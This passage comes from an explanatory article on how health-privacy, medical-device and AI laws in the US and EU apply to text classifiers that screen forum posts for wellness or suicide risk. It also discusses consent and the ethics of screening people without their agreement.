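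HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, covers organisations such as hospitals and insurers. Celedonia and colleagues explain that it applies to a hospital that predicts suicide from medical records, but generally not to a social-media company that does so from posts.

### When a classifier becomes a medical device

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction or treatment of disease in individuals. The US definition is similar. In 2021, Facebook added a note to its posts saying that its algorithms "are not intended to diagnose or treat any mental health" condition, wording that closely follows this legal test.

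The same wellness classifier could therefore fall on either side of the line:

- A forum that counts posts about work to decide which advice pages to write has no medical purpose, and the result doesn't concern any individual patient.
- A company that sells the classifier to clinics to find patients with early depression has a medical purpose, even if it calls the product a wellness tool.

Liyanage and colleagues say their filters help detect troubled wellness dimensions early, because these may lead to severe mental disorders if unaddressed. If a company advertised a product with that claim, the product would probably count as a medical device.

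In the EU, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device of class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as it could with suicide risk.

US law exempts software for a healthy lifestyle from medical-device regulation if the software is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. It also exempts some software that supports professionals' decisions, but not software that advises patients directly. The professionals must be able to check the basis for the software's recommendations themselves. A wellness classifier might not meet this condition, because the words its attention highlights rarely match the annotators' reasons.

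The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, convened its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2025 to discuss mental-health devices that use generative AI. The committee focused on a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe for depression. The FDA had not authorised any generative-AI device for mental health by then, and it doesn't have to follow the committee's advice. General-purpose chatbots that make no medical claims mostly remain outside the FDA's device rules.

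New York (since November 2025) and California (since January 2026) require companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting and responding to users' expressions of suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. Neither law sets a minimum accuracy for detection.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers emotions in text

The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition don't apply to a classifier that uses only the words of a post. Article 3 defines an emotion-recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The Act bans such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from what someone writes, but it does cover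 inferring them from how someone types.

An employer could therefore run a wellness classifier on staff messages without breaking this rule, but that would still be very hard to justify under the GDPR.

The Act could still treat a wellness classifier as high-risk because of its use. It would do so if the classifier were a medical device that needs an independent assessment. It could also do so if a public authority used the classifier to decide who receives health care, or if a hospital used it to prioritise emergency patients.

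The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as decisions about access to public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Makers of high-risk systems will have to declare the systems' accuracy, provide for human oversight, and use training data that represents the people the systems will be used on. That last requirement would be hard to meet with WellXplain, because its public files contain no information about the writers' age, sex or country.

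### Consent to research and consent to screening

The main US rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, mostly don't require consent for research on publicly available information, such as public posts. The makers of the wellness datasets relied instead on leaving out usernames and, for the Reddit posts, rephrasing the text. Liyanage and colleagues add that the posts generated by ChatGPT further protect privacy because no real person wrote them.

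These measures make it harder to trace a post to its writer, but they give less protection to other people the post mentions, such as a former partner or a brother with depression, who had no say in what the writer published. Celedonia and colleagues raise the same concern about Facebook, whose algorithms could reveal details about the health of users' spouses or children.

Removing usernames also can't resolve the objection that forum members never agreed to be screened. It protects people in a dataset, but a screening tool has to know who wrote a post to help that person. Someone who accepts that a stranger may read their post might still object to a program assessing their mental health from it. Radar's critics made this point about public tweets.

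The label could also reach people who don't intend to help. *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums*, a 2026 study of a similar classifier, warns that advertisers, employers who monitor staff, or anyone who wants to profile people without their consent could use such tools.

Celedonia and colleagues propose an ethical review before a platform collects sensitive data, and users' consent to the specific project. They also favour treating platforms as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality like those of doctors. A duty of loyalty would prevent a forum from selling its wellness labels to an insurer, for example, even if its terms of use allowed it.

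A screening tool that asked for consent would miss some of the people who most need help, because they would decline or never see the question. But members of a moderated support forum already expect moderators to read their posts. Using a label only to change the order in which moderators read posts is less intrusive than alerting a follower or calling the police, and a forum could explain it in a sentence when people join.
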